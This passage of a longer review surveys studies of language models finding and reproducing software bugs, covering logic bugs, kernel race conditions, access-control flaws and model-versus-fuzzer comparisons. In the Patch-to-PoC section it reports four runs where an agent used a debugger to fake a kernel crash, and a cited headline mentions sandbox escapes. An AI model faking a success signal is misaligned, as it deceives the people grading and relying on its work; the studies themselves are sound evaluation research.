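The choice of libraries probably makes the results better than they would be for most software. A compressor, an image decoder or a database takes an input and returns an output, so breaking a rule usually produces a wrong answer. Many of the rules are also well known. Decompressing a file should restore the original, and public standards describe PNG and SQL. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), which covers compilers, databases and other systems, found that even some documented rules are hard to check because the program's output doesn't reveal the behaviour they concern. Anthropic's scoring would never detect a leak through running time, and it would detect a race condition only if the harmful order of events happened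 to occur during grading.

Anthropic's researchers also assumed that a successful input was a sign that the model had reasoned correctly about the violated invariant. In tests on labelled code, however, models often reached the right verdict with the wrong explanation. Those models only had to answer yes or no, which is much easier to guess than an input on which two versions of a program behave differently. Still, with three runs of up to 1,000 inputs each, some hits could be lucky, especially when the rule indicates which kind of input to vary. The informed scores may therefore overstate how well the model understood the bugs.

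Luck is unlikely to have created the gap, though, because lucky hits in the blind setting would have narrowed it. The main conclusion still holds for libraries of this kind. Mythos 5 rarely failed when it had the rule, and most of its blind misses came from failing to identify the right rule to check.

### Newer models and remembered bugs

The team ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, rediscovered one of the 21 bugs, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, found five. Mythos 5 found 11, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Kovacs (2026) reported the release of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

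In about 14 months, the best of these scores rose from 5% to 71%. The increase from 11 to 15 could be due to chance, but the increase from 1 to 15 is too large for that. The series mixes models of different sizes and prices, so it doesn't cleanly measure progress over time, but it does show that a figure for blind detection of logic bugs can go out of date within months.

Memorization accounts for some of the rise. The researchers tested for it by asking each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any source code. Antipov notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. This inflates their blind scores, because a model that has memorized a bug doesn't need to infer the rule. The gap between the blind and informed settings would probably be wider on unfamiliar bugs, since memorization can add little to an informed score that is already near the maximum.

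A check like this can err in both directions. A model that can't describe a bug when asked may still recognize the faulty code. A model may also recall that a library once had a certain bug but be unable to build an input that triggers it.

Using only recent bugs avoids most of this problem. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) tests models on nine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos models had found. Its author, an independent developer sceptical of Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos, believes all nine became public after every tested model's training data ends. A bug qualifies only if a strong model can identify it when pointed directly at the code. A model that misses a bug when it isn't told where to look has therefore failed to locate a bug that models can understand.

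### New bugs in four systems

Anthropic also used the two stronger methods to look for unreported bugs in current software, where the model could not have memorized the answers. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports which method worked on each system.

| System | Rule that the code broke | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS, a helper program for the Finder | An ordinary user can't take over system files | Code review | Apple fixed it in macOS Tahoe 26.6 |
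| Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips | The chip loads only the firmware it has verified | Code review | Developers fixed it |
| Linux eBPF verifier, which vets small programs before the kernel runs them | The verifier accepts no program that could access memory unsafely | Informal proofs | More than 100 violations; fixes are under way |
| Rust compiler | Code that the compiler accepts as safe never touches freed memory | Informal proofs | Several dozen violations, some already fixed |

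The method that succeeded on each system fits the benchmark results. A verifier and a compiler each have one well-known overriding rule, which is to reject unsafe programs. When Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, the model was therefore effectively working in the informed setting, where proofs had found all 21 bugs. The macOS helper and Caliptra have no such rule, and code review, which had the higher blind score, succeeded on them. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody has reported how often either method failed on them.

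These flaws also fit more than one class. Apple attributed the macOS flaw to a race condition. The Caliptra flaw let someone swap the firmware after it was verified but before it was loaded, so it also depends on the order of events. In the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler, a logic error lets through programs that then misuse memory. In one eBPF flaw from 2020, the verifier wrongly applied to a 32-bit comparison the rule that a pointer is never null, so it accepted programs that could read memory unsafely.

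Faisal reports that Anthropic describes the Rust cases as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust specialist and asked experienced Rust developers to check the main example before he filed it. Other candidates are still waiting for review.

### Rules from documentation

Property-based testing turns an inferred rule into an automatic check. A developer states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a testing framework generates inputs to search for a counterexample. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent do the developer's part. It read the code, function names and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, proposed rules, wrote tests for them, and reconsidered each failure before reporting a bug.

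The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval: 41% to 70%). They judged 32% both valid and worth reporting, as the other valid reports described bugs too minor to report. When a model ranked all the reports, 86% of the 21 highest-scoring were valid and 81% were worth reporting.

A blog post on the project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, shows where the rules came from. Some were general knowledge, such as that random samples from a Wald distribution must be positive. A NumPy function sometimes returned negative ones. Other rules followed from the code's purpose. If a function splits a dictionary into pieces, joining them should restore the original, but in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services it didn't. Maintainers accepted fixes for both bugs.

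In another case, the agent inferred that python-dateutil's function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. Under the Julian calendar, it returned another day for some years. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule to test.

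These figures measure only precision. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures recall, using 100 problems built on 40 Python libraries. A language model proposed the bugs, the researchers reviewed them, and each one breaks a rule that an agent can derive from the documentation. The best agent found 83% of them. That falls between Mythos 5's blind and informed scores for code review, as one would expect if the hard part is finding the rule. But the models and bugs differ too much for a strict comparison, and planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones.

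Documented rules also help find new bugs outside Python. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, an agent took most of its rules from documentation and found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed, in all ten programs it tested. Most of the bugs the study reported produced wrong results without a crash.

A bug of this kind is not necessarily a security flaw, even if a maintainer confirms it. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month while suspecting that cases billions of users had never encountered might not matter much. Attackers look for such cases, but they need ones they can exploit for some gain. Counts of broken rules can therefore overstate what these methods contribute to security.

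### Access control and business rules

The rules of web applications are harder to infer. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) explains that each application's intended policy comes from its designers or the business it serves, so the same access can be a vulnerability in one application and legitimate in another.

Some of these rules can still be recovered from the code. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABSENTIA* that an agent can infer who may act on what, but searches without direction and so never examines many of the places where a check is missing. Their system gives general agents a systematic way to cover an application and decide what to inspect. Their diagnosis resembles the alternative reading of Anthropic's gap, in which the model could have worked out the rule but never singled it out.

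Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on 30 access-control flaws from 25 projects, all published in 2025 or later. As an example of this class, they describe a page that returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to the person asking, which is the same kind of flaw as the transfer service's missing ownership check. ABSENTIA flagged 19 of the 30 vulnerable versions, and for 17 of those it also passed the fixed version. This gives a pair-correctness of 57% (95% confidence interval 37% to 75%).

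That is the best published result here for access control in whole applications, and it is well above the scores for improper access control in tests on labelled code. Those tests used other flaws and models, so the improvement can't all be due to the search method. The precision is less certain. A language model checked ABSENTIA's findings and confirmed 51% of them, but a verifier that has to infer the policy itself can make the same mistake as the system it is checking. Duarte and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

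Sellers of security tools describe these abilities more confidently. When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security in February 2026, VentureBeat wrote that the product catches flaws in business logic and access control "that no rule set covers". Measured results support only the weaker claim that models catch some of these flaws and miss many. Anthropic has a direct interest in the question. Its product page, *Claude Security*, describes the scanner as built on capabilities that the Frontier Red Team refined, and the same team designed the 21-bug experiment, ran it on Anthropic's own models and graded it. The fixes by Apple and the Caliptra developers independently confirm that those new bugs were real, but they do not confirm the recall figures.

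Researchers have the least evidence on business rules, such as who must approve a refund or how often a customer may use a discount, and they seldom score them separately. The closest figure is Claude Opus 4.8's average of 23% on logic flaws in running applications, but that category includes more than business rules, and the figure predates the newest models.

Better reasoning may help less here than it did with compressors and databases. Suppose the transfer service lets an accountant debit a client's account. This is a serious flaw unless the client has agreed to it, and that agreement may be in a contract or known to whoever runs the service. In the two-step estimate, a stronger model can raise informed recall and notice more hints in the code, but *q* cannot rise much when the code contains no hints. Somebody who knows the business has to state the rule. The search then moves into the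 informed setting, where Mythos 5 missed almost nothing in libraries, but nobody has yet shown that models do as well with stated rules in web applications.

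## Reproduction experiments with race conditions and memory lifetime errors

A strong model usually succeeded on known logic bugs once it had the violated rule. Race conditions and temporal memory bugs are harder to trigger because they appear only when events happen in a particular order, so a model may know exactly what is wrong with the code and still fail to trigger the bug. Reproduction experiments, in which the model must trigger a known flaw, measure this difficulty.

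### Why order and lifetime are harder than bounds

The evidence for a use-after-free is often spread over several functions, whereas an unchecked copy may be visible in one line. The reader also has to work out how the program can get from freeing the memory to using it again through the old address. *PICASSO* (2026), which describes a hardware defence against such bugs, associates them with non-deterministic behaviour, since the program may have reused the freed memory for something else before reading it through the old address.

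In a race, the reader also has to consider how the steps of different threads can interleave. If one thread performs *m* steps and another performs *n*, the number of possible orders is

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! × *n*!)

Each transfer in the earlier example reads the balance, checks it and writes the new one, so the steps of two transfers can run in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 possible orders. Only the two orders in which one transfer finishes before the other starts are safe, and the other 18 lose a payment. With ten steps each, there would be 184,756 orders. But the orders are not equally likely, and an ordinary test will usually produce a safe one because each transfer is so short that it tends to finish before the next begins.

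A run without a failure is weak evidence that the code is correct. Naeem and Henry (2026) measured this in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, using an old race condition in runc, which starts containers (isolated environments for running software). The median window for the harmful change was at most 28 microseconds. The flaw appeared in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs, but in all 100 runs when a testing tool paused runc until the change was complete.

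If one run exposes a flaw with probability *p*, then *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the runc flaw, *p* is about 0.30, so it takes nine runs to bring that probability below 5%. Naeem and Henry also cite a race that appeared on one system in about seven of every ten million attempts. Getting below 5% for that race would take about 4.5 million runs.

A trigger that has worked before may fail when it is run again. *ARVO* (2026), which builds an archive of reproducible vulnerabilities, tried existing triggers for 100 Linux kernel bugs. Twenty of the triggers caused no crash within the time limit, mainly because the bugs were race conditions.

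### A hundred kernel bugs and their patches

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) has the most detailed comparison between these classes. It uses 100 bugs from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for demonstrating exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. Every bug in the set is therefore one that somebody has triggered, which isn't true of kernel CVEs in general.

An agent called K-REPRO received the patch that fixed each bug, the source code from just before the patch, and a virtual machine running the vulnerable kernel. It could read code, write and run test programs, and inspect the kernel with a debugger, but it could not search the internet. A run counted as a success if the kernel crashed, and a sanitizer was active to make silent memory errors visible. For the stronger setting, Pu and colleagues checked by hand whether each crash came from the patched bug.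 They also found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, and counted these as failures.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning level reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs, at an average cost of $4 per bug. GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort reproduced 47. Both did much worse on races than on other bugs. Codex Max reproduced 7 of 24 races (29.2%) and 49 of 76 other bugs (64.5%), while Codex reproduced 5 races (20.8%) and 42 other bugs (55.3%).

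An odds ratio puts such gaps on a common scale. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the stronger setting, they are 7/17 = 0.41 for races and 49/27 = 1.81 for the other bugs, which gives an odds ratio of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.62). The interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

### Separating lifetime from concurrency

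Temporal bugs also appeared harder than spatial ones, but this could be because more of them were races. Of the 82 use-after-free and double-free bugs, 22 were races, compared with one of the 16 out-of-bounds bugs. The table separates the two factors for the stronger setting and omits two bugs of rarer types.

| | Out of bounds | Use-after-free or double free |
|---|---|---|
| Not a race | 13 of 15 reproduced | 36 of 60 reproduced |
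| Race | 1 of 1 reproduced | 6 of 22 reproduced |

Among the bugs that were not races, the success rate was 60% for temporal bugs (36 of 60) and 87% for spatial ones (13 of 15). The corresponding odds of success were 1.5 and 6.5, giving an odds ratio of about 0.23, which may make the difference seem larger than it is.

Pu and colleagues used all 98 bugs and adjusted for the uneven share of races with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the comparisons from the two rows:

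OR = Σ(*ad*/*N*) / Σ(*bc*/*N*)

In each row, *a* and *b* are the successes and failures on temporal bugs, *c* and *d* are those on spatial bugs, and *N* is the total number of bugs. This gives

(36 × 2/75 + 6 × 0/23) / (24 × 13/75 + 16 × 1/23) = 0.96/4.86 = 0.20

The adjusted ratio, for which the paper reports *p* = 0.023, is thus close to the 0.23 for non-race bugs. The two ratios differ only because of the single out-of-bounds race, which the agent happened to reproduce. That bug also affects the *p*-value, since the same test on the non-race bugs alone gives about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The weaker setting shows a larger gap, with an adjusted ratio of 0.13 (*p* = 0.002), but it was tested on the same bugs and so is not independent evidence. Because there are only 16 spatial bugs, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

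The table also shows that, even among temporal bugs, only 27% of races were reproduced, compared with 60% of the rest. Concurrency and object lifetime therefore seem to be separate difficulties, and many kernel bugs involve both. This may be one reason the distinction between spatial and temporal bugs explained only part of the results on labelled code.

### Leakage, repeated runs and causes of failure

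Because KernelCTF publishes accounts of many of its bugs, the models might have memorized the answers. Their training data ended on September 30, 2024. The stronger setting reproduced 58.6% of the 58 bugs patched before that date and 52.4% of the 42 patched later. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.55), but the sample is small, and the true drop could be as large as about 26 percentage points. Races made up about 24% of both groups, so the later bugs were not easier in that respect. Memorization may have helped, but it can't explain most of the successes on the later bugs.

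Repeating the experiment with the stronger setting reproduced 52% of the bugs, compared with 56% in the first run. The first run reproduced eleven bugs that the second missed, and the second reproduced seven that the first missed, so together they reproduced 63 bugs. A third attempt at the remaining bugs reproduced one more, bringing the total to 64%, and further attempts added none. The paper doesn't report how many of the extra successes were race conditions.

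More attempts eventually stopped helping, which suggests that bad timing did not cause most failures. Pu and colleagues examined 13 publicly explained bugs that the agent never reproduced in any setting. The agent had misunderstood the cause of the bug in eight cases, the environment was unsuitable in three, and the agent missed a narrow race window in only two. In one of the misunderstood cases, the patch mentioned one kind of kernel object, and the agent kept trying to trigger a use-after-free of that object, but the memory error affected a related object that the patch never named.

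The agent's failed runs usually still reached the right code. In the stronger setting, the agent placed breakpoints (markers that pause a program at a chosen line) in 29 of its failed runs, and the kernel reached at least one of them every time. Removing the debugger lowered the success rate in this setting by only one percentage point. The debugger let the agent confirm that its test reached the suspected code, but seldom helped it arrange the order of events that a race requires.

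The developers' message explaining the patch mattered more. Without it, the success rate fell from 56% to 39%. Removing the message made no difference when it had not acknowledged a triggerable flaw. As with logic bugs, the model did better when it was told what was wrong.

That help also limits what the experiment can show about discovery. A patch shows which code is faulty and how to correct it, whereas a model searching for unknown races first has to suspect the right pair of code paths. Discovery rates could also be higher than reproduction rates, since a model might recognize a race in the source without being able to trigger it. The models date from late 2025, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

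### Results with 2026 models

In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt K-REPRO from its published description and tested it with different models on 50 different kernel CVEs. The rebuilt version reproduced 42% of them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40% with Qwen-3.8-Flash. Their own system, ReproCue, reproduced 60% and 48%, respectively, with the same models.

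These figures look no better than those from 2025, but the two Flash models are lighter than the strongest models of 2026, and the scoring was strict. A crash counted only if it matched the bug in the report. K-REPRO also caused seven non-matching crashes with DeepSeek and nine with Qwen. If every crash had counted, its scores would have been 56% and 58%. A crash is therefore useful evidence that something is wrong, but someone still has to check that it is the intended bug.

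ReproCue does better partly because it can change the test environment. It learned from 317 successful reproductions which steps each part of the kernel requires, and a second agent builds and configures the kernel. When Wu and colleagues applied it to 100 recent warnings from an AI code reviewer, 61 needed a non-default environment. Some race conditions needed several processor cores, for example, so an agent working in a fixed environment could fail to reproduce them even if it understood them.

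Wu and colleagues report results by kernel subsystem rather than vulnerability class, so their results don't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap for races. The evidence for the strongest models consists of individual finds. Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) describes a race in the Linux file system XFS that the security company found in July 2026 while using Claude Mythos Preview in a manual audit. The University of Toronto's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation in XFS (“RefluXFS”)* (2026) dates the flaw to February 2017, so it had lasted more than nine years.

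This discovery shows that a model can help uncover an old race in heavily reviewed code, but the search had considerable guidance. Qualys asked the model for a flaw similar to Dirty COW, a well-known kernel race from 2016, and narrowed the request after the first passes found nothing. A single success is also not enough to estimate the model's recall.

### Fuzzers and schedulers under an agent's direction

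Other researchers have combined models with tools that run concurrent code many times or control the order in which its operations run. Bajaj and colleagues, for example, found a race in Linux networking code (CVE-2026-31419). The faulty code loops through a group of devices and sends a packet to each one. Every device gets a copy except the last, which gets the original. If another thread added a device during the loop, the code could treat two devices as the last, and the kernel would use the original packet after freeing it. The fix counts the devices before the loop begins and uses that count to identify the last one.

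Fuzzers without such guidance had missed this race for over four years. The agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, connected the functions that send packets with those that change the group, and directed a fuzzer to spend more time on both. The fuzzer eventually ran them in the harmful order. Its crash report showed a use-after-free but gave no reliable way to reproduce it. The agent then proposed the race as the cause and wrote a test to confirm it, which took several hours and many failed attempts.

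In this case, the agent decided where to look, and the fuzzer did enough runs for the threads to execute in the required order by chance. This approach works less well when the timing window is narrower or when several conditions have to coincide.

*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) gives an agent more direct control over the order in which threads run. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first runs a program and records which threads access which shared variables. The agent reads the relevant code, proposes a possible bug, and writes a short plan stating the order in which events must happen and the values certain variables must have. A scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, tries to follow the plan and chooses at random where the plan doesn't specify a choice. The agent then revises the plan based on what happened in the run.

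REINS found one bug in SpiderMonkey, the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The engine kept a list of compiled code blocks and a separate flag recording whether the list had any entries. If one thread removed the last entry and paused before updating the flag, another could add an entry, and the first would then wrongly mark the list as empty. The agent's first plan produced this sequence in every run without causing a crash. The agent worked out that the second thread also had to rely on the flag's incorrect value before a later update corrected it, and its next plan caused the crash.

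REINS found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed the three in SpiderMonkey. But its advantage over schedulers without a model was modest. On 52 small programs with one bug each, it found 48 bugs and the best alternative found 47. On 75 larger programs containing 1,500 planted bugs, it found 769 and the best alternative found 731. It did worse than the best alternative on bugs that required a variable to reach an unusual value through a long series of steps, even when the agent had understood the condition.

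Another test, on five versions of the video encoder x264, separates the model's contribution from that of the tools. Each setup ran once on the same 100 planted bugs.

| Setup | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Full REINS | 68 |
| REINS without inspecting the source before proposing bugs | 56 |
| Ordinary agent with the same scheduler | 46 |
| REINS without observing runs before proposing bugs | 41 |
| Scheduler making random choices, no model | 30 |

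The full REINS system found every bug that random scheduling did, and 38 more. Observing the program mattered most. With only the source code to read, the agent often suspected code that never ran on the given input, and the share of its investigations that triggered a bug fell from 17.6% to 6.6%. These results are for x264, one of the programs on which REINS did best, so the gains on other software may be smaller.

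Models can also help without planning the order. *Breaking the Coupling* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used them only to write pairs of inputs likely to touch the same kernel data. A conventional scheduler then delayed one memory access to test whether the other could happen at the same time. In 24-hour tests on each of eight parts of the Linux kernel, this method confirmed 76 data races with GPT-5.4 and 79 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 41 when the inputs came from random changes instead of a model.

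These experiments show that models and tools for exploring orderings work well together, but they don't show that models need such tools. The ordinary agent in the x264 test also had the scheduler, and nobody has yet run the same agent on the same races with and without it. K-REPRO comes closest to a model working alone. It could force an order only with its own test programs and a debugger, and it reproduced 29% of the races it was tested on. These were all exploitable Linux kernel bugs, so that figure can't be compared directly with results on planted bugs.

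On small programs, a model can prove that a harmful order of operations exists instead of waiting for it to occur when the program runs. *Mizzle* (2026) describes a logic for writing such proofs, which a proof checker verifies. Agents found and proved the bug in every run, on examples of unsafe memory sharing and faulty concurrent data structures. They had a written guide to the proof method, and the researchers had inserted the data-structure bugs by hand. The experiments were designed to measure the cost of a proof, so they give little evidence of how often a model would find a race in a large program.

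Most of these methods also depend on a visible failure. REINS detects crashes, failed checks and hangs, and K-REPRO needs a kernel crash. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it, and it may do no damage. In a three-week campaign with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhang, Bai and colleagues found 187 data races and judged 128 of them benign. Of the 59 harmful ones, only seven could corrupt memory or cause a denial of service. Another 39 could corrupt important data, and 13 could make the kernel behave unexpectedly. Detecting corrupted data or unexpected kernel behavior often requires a rule about the correct result. The transfer service needs such a rule because the race leaves a customer with 99 instead of 19 and the program keeps running.

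## Comparisons of models and fuzzers on the same code

When nobody knows which bugs a program contains, researchers can run two methods on the same code and see what each finds that the other misses. This is more informative than a list of successes. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's published finds a "highlight reel" because the company had not disclosed how often its model wrongly flagged correct code.

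### A model and a fuzzer on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Google built Big Sleep, an agent that uses a language model to look for vulnerabilities, partly to find bugs that fuzzers miss. Google's security research team, Project Zero (2024), said this after Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in SQLite that SQLite's own fuzzing had missed. Another 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing didn't find the bug either, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

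*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. Google runs both on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep reviews the latest changes once a day and writes a test for each bug it finds. The comparison covers April to September 2026, and its outcome depends on which reports are counted.

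| Reports counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities, with at least one fix, and not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

Counting only vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's reports. Many of its early reports described legitimate configuration and integration bugs that had little effect on security, such as a mechanism that did not yet block unsafe settings properly.

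Requiring a fix then removes 79% of Fuzzilli's remaining reports but only 53% of Big Sleep's. Many of the Fuzzilli reports were probably repeats. In one case, the system that files the reports opened one in May and closed it later that day without any developer touching it. The crash most likely came from a bug that already had a report, and it stopped when developers fixed that bug. The system didn't match the two reports because the crashes looked slightly different.

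Groß calls the final result of 45 to 37 roughly a tie, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison doesn't show which tool costs less per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either one to minimize that cost.

Of the specific bugs the two tools reported, 25% overlapped. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a bug one tool reported, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put the overlap at roughly 60%. Either figure leaves a substantial share of the vulnerabilities that only one method could find, and Groß recommends using both. Groß is first author on the paper that presented Fuzzilli (Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *FUZZILLI*) and so is not a neutral judge of it, but the post includes the bug-tracker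 searches behind the counts.

A fuzzer's design suggests which bugs it is likely to miss. Fuzzilli creates test programs by altering ones it has kept, and slides from the HITCON security conference describe its reach as basically one mutation away from that collection. It may therefore miss bugs that need several particular changes at once. In a 2023 talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said concurrency bugs remain hard to find by fuzzing. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) identifies logic bugs in mature code as another difficult type, and these often take several steps of reasoning to trigger. More computing power doesn't necessarily help. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Java vulnerabilities that required structured, meaningful inputs, which random changes couldn't produce.

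A fuzzer, by contrast, can hit a bug in a change that looks harmless to a reader, because it can test code whether or not the code looks suspicious.

### Three models on three libraries

Models also differ from one another in what they find. The company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, all widely used. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and issues that no input could reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 in two models' and one in all three, so 17% were found by more than one model.

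Echo tried to exploit the 55 of these issues that the models had rated High or Critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 were confirmed as severe, 11 worked but did far less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work. Echo did not test the other 66 issues, which had passed only the filters.

GLM-5.3 wrote the tests for all three competitors' findings, including its own, although Echo judged it the least reliable of the three at deciding what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 failures could therefore come from bad tests of real bugs.

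False findings make the overlap between models look lower than it is, because two models are unlikely to report the same false bug. If 24% of all 121 issues were false, the same share as among the 55 that Echo tested, and each false issue was reported by only one model, about 92 real issues would remain. Of those, 71 (77%) would have been found by only one model each. False findings therefore can't explain most of the disagreement.

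Chance might explain more of the difference between models, because each model ran only once on each project. *An age of experimentation* (Dullien, 2026), a talk by a security researcher at OpenAI, warned that adding language models to a workflow adds randomness. Even the agent guided by patches reproduced partly different kernel bugs in each run, and runs of an open-ended search would probably differ more. Echo would have had to run each model several times to separate differences between models from differences between runs.

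Echo also has a commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes it as a software supply chain company, and its co-founder Eylam Milner used the study to argue that firms must continuously validate findings and deliver fixes. Outsiders can't check the findings yet because Echo has not named the three projects while their maintainers are still dealing with the reports. In practice, an attacker using one model could find a flaw that a defender using another had missed.

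Echo researcher Yuval Saggie gave different reasons why two models missed a confirmed flaw in the JavaScript package that only Mythos 5.1 found. GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack.

### Attention and understanding

A model may miss a flaw because it did not examine the right code closely or because it examined that code and did not recognize the problem. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, offers a way to distinguish these causes. Semgrep tested five public models on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found. It ran each model eight times on the whole source file and eight times on only the function that contains the flaw. It divided the flaw into three parts and recorded which parts each answer identified.

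| Model | Whole file: mentioned the flawed function | Whole file: made it the main finding | Function alone: named at least one part | Function alone: named all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
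| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 never mentioned the function when given the whole file but always identified part of the flaw when given the function alone, so it clearly had trouble picking the function out of the file. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the function every time, but in seven of eight runs it ranked another bug as more important. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed even when given the function alone.

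Better attention would not have been enough, however. Given the function alone, the models identified all three parts of the flaw in only four of the 40 runs, and in one of those four runs the model classified the code as safe. The other four models could detect that something was wrong, but they missed the same part of the flaw in 28 of their 32 runs.

A FreeBSD memory-safety bug in the same test was easier to understand. When given the whole file, GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding in two of eight runs. When given only that function, it succeeded in all eight and explained part of how the bug works each time. Most of GPT-5.4's difficulty with this bug was in locating it.

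Preselecting a function also suggests to a model that it probably contains a flaw, just as a stated rule did in the rediscovery experiments. Semgrep asked the models to find "the vulnerability" and did not include patched versions to check for false alarms. Positive Technologies' *AI Code Review* describes a test in which several small models each reviewed patched code three times. Only GPT-OSS-120B recognized it as safe every time, while Qwen3 32B did so twice and Codestral once. The same caution applies to a test by the security company AISLE, in which all eight models caught the FreeBSD bug, because AISLE gave them code snippets taken from Anthropic's public examples, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

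Semgrep concludes that discovering a flaw is far harder than verifying one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* counts even the function-level results in the same data as mostly failures. The difference is whether a partly correct explanation counts as a success.

A better search procedure can make up for some lack of attention. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent, with many parallel attempts and a second pass to filter the results. The agent split each file into chunks and examined them separately. According to a summary of that work, *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in all three runs.

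The contrast with Semgrep's zero out of eight suggests that Opus 4.6 could recognize the flaw if something made it examine every part of the file. But both samples are tiny. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and Anthropic's search for the flaw took about a thousand runs. Vidoc Security also knew which files contained the bugs, so its result doesn't show how well the procedure would work across an entire operating system.

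### Differences between models and within classes

In Semgrep's whole-file tests, results varied more between models than between runs of the same model. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the flawed OpenBSD function in all eight runs but the flawed FreeBSD function in only one. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the OpenBSD function but mentioned the FreeBSD one in seven runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain this reversal, so some of the disagreement between models must be systematic. Two bugs are far too few to show which vulnerability classes each model is good at finding.

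SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* tested four models on two codebases and tried to describe what each does well. Together, the models found 53 categories of vulnerability. Claude did best at reasoning about a program's architecture, and GLM-5 did best at tracing data through the program. Gemma 4 was good at recognizing patterns in individual lines, and Qwen 3.6 had the broadest coverage. These descriptions summarize what the models found and are not recall rates, but they fit the idea that models miss different flaws partly because they search differently.

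Recall also varies widely within a single class. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tests models on missing access checks like the one in the transfer service. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra 29.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 14.3% and Mythos 13.9%. Opus 4.8 had lower recall than its predecessor, and Mythos, famous for finding memory-safety bugs, had the lowest of these five. Precision was much higher, at 80% for both Mythos and Opus 4.7. The low recall is consistent with the poor results for access control in tests on labelled code.

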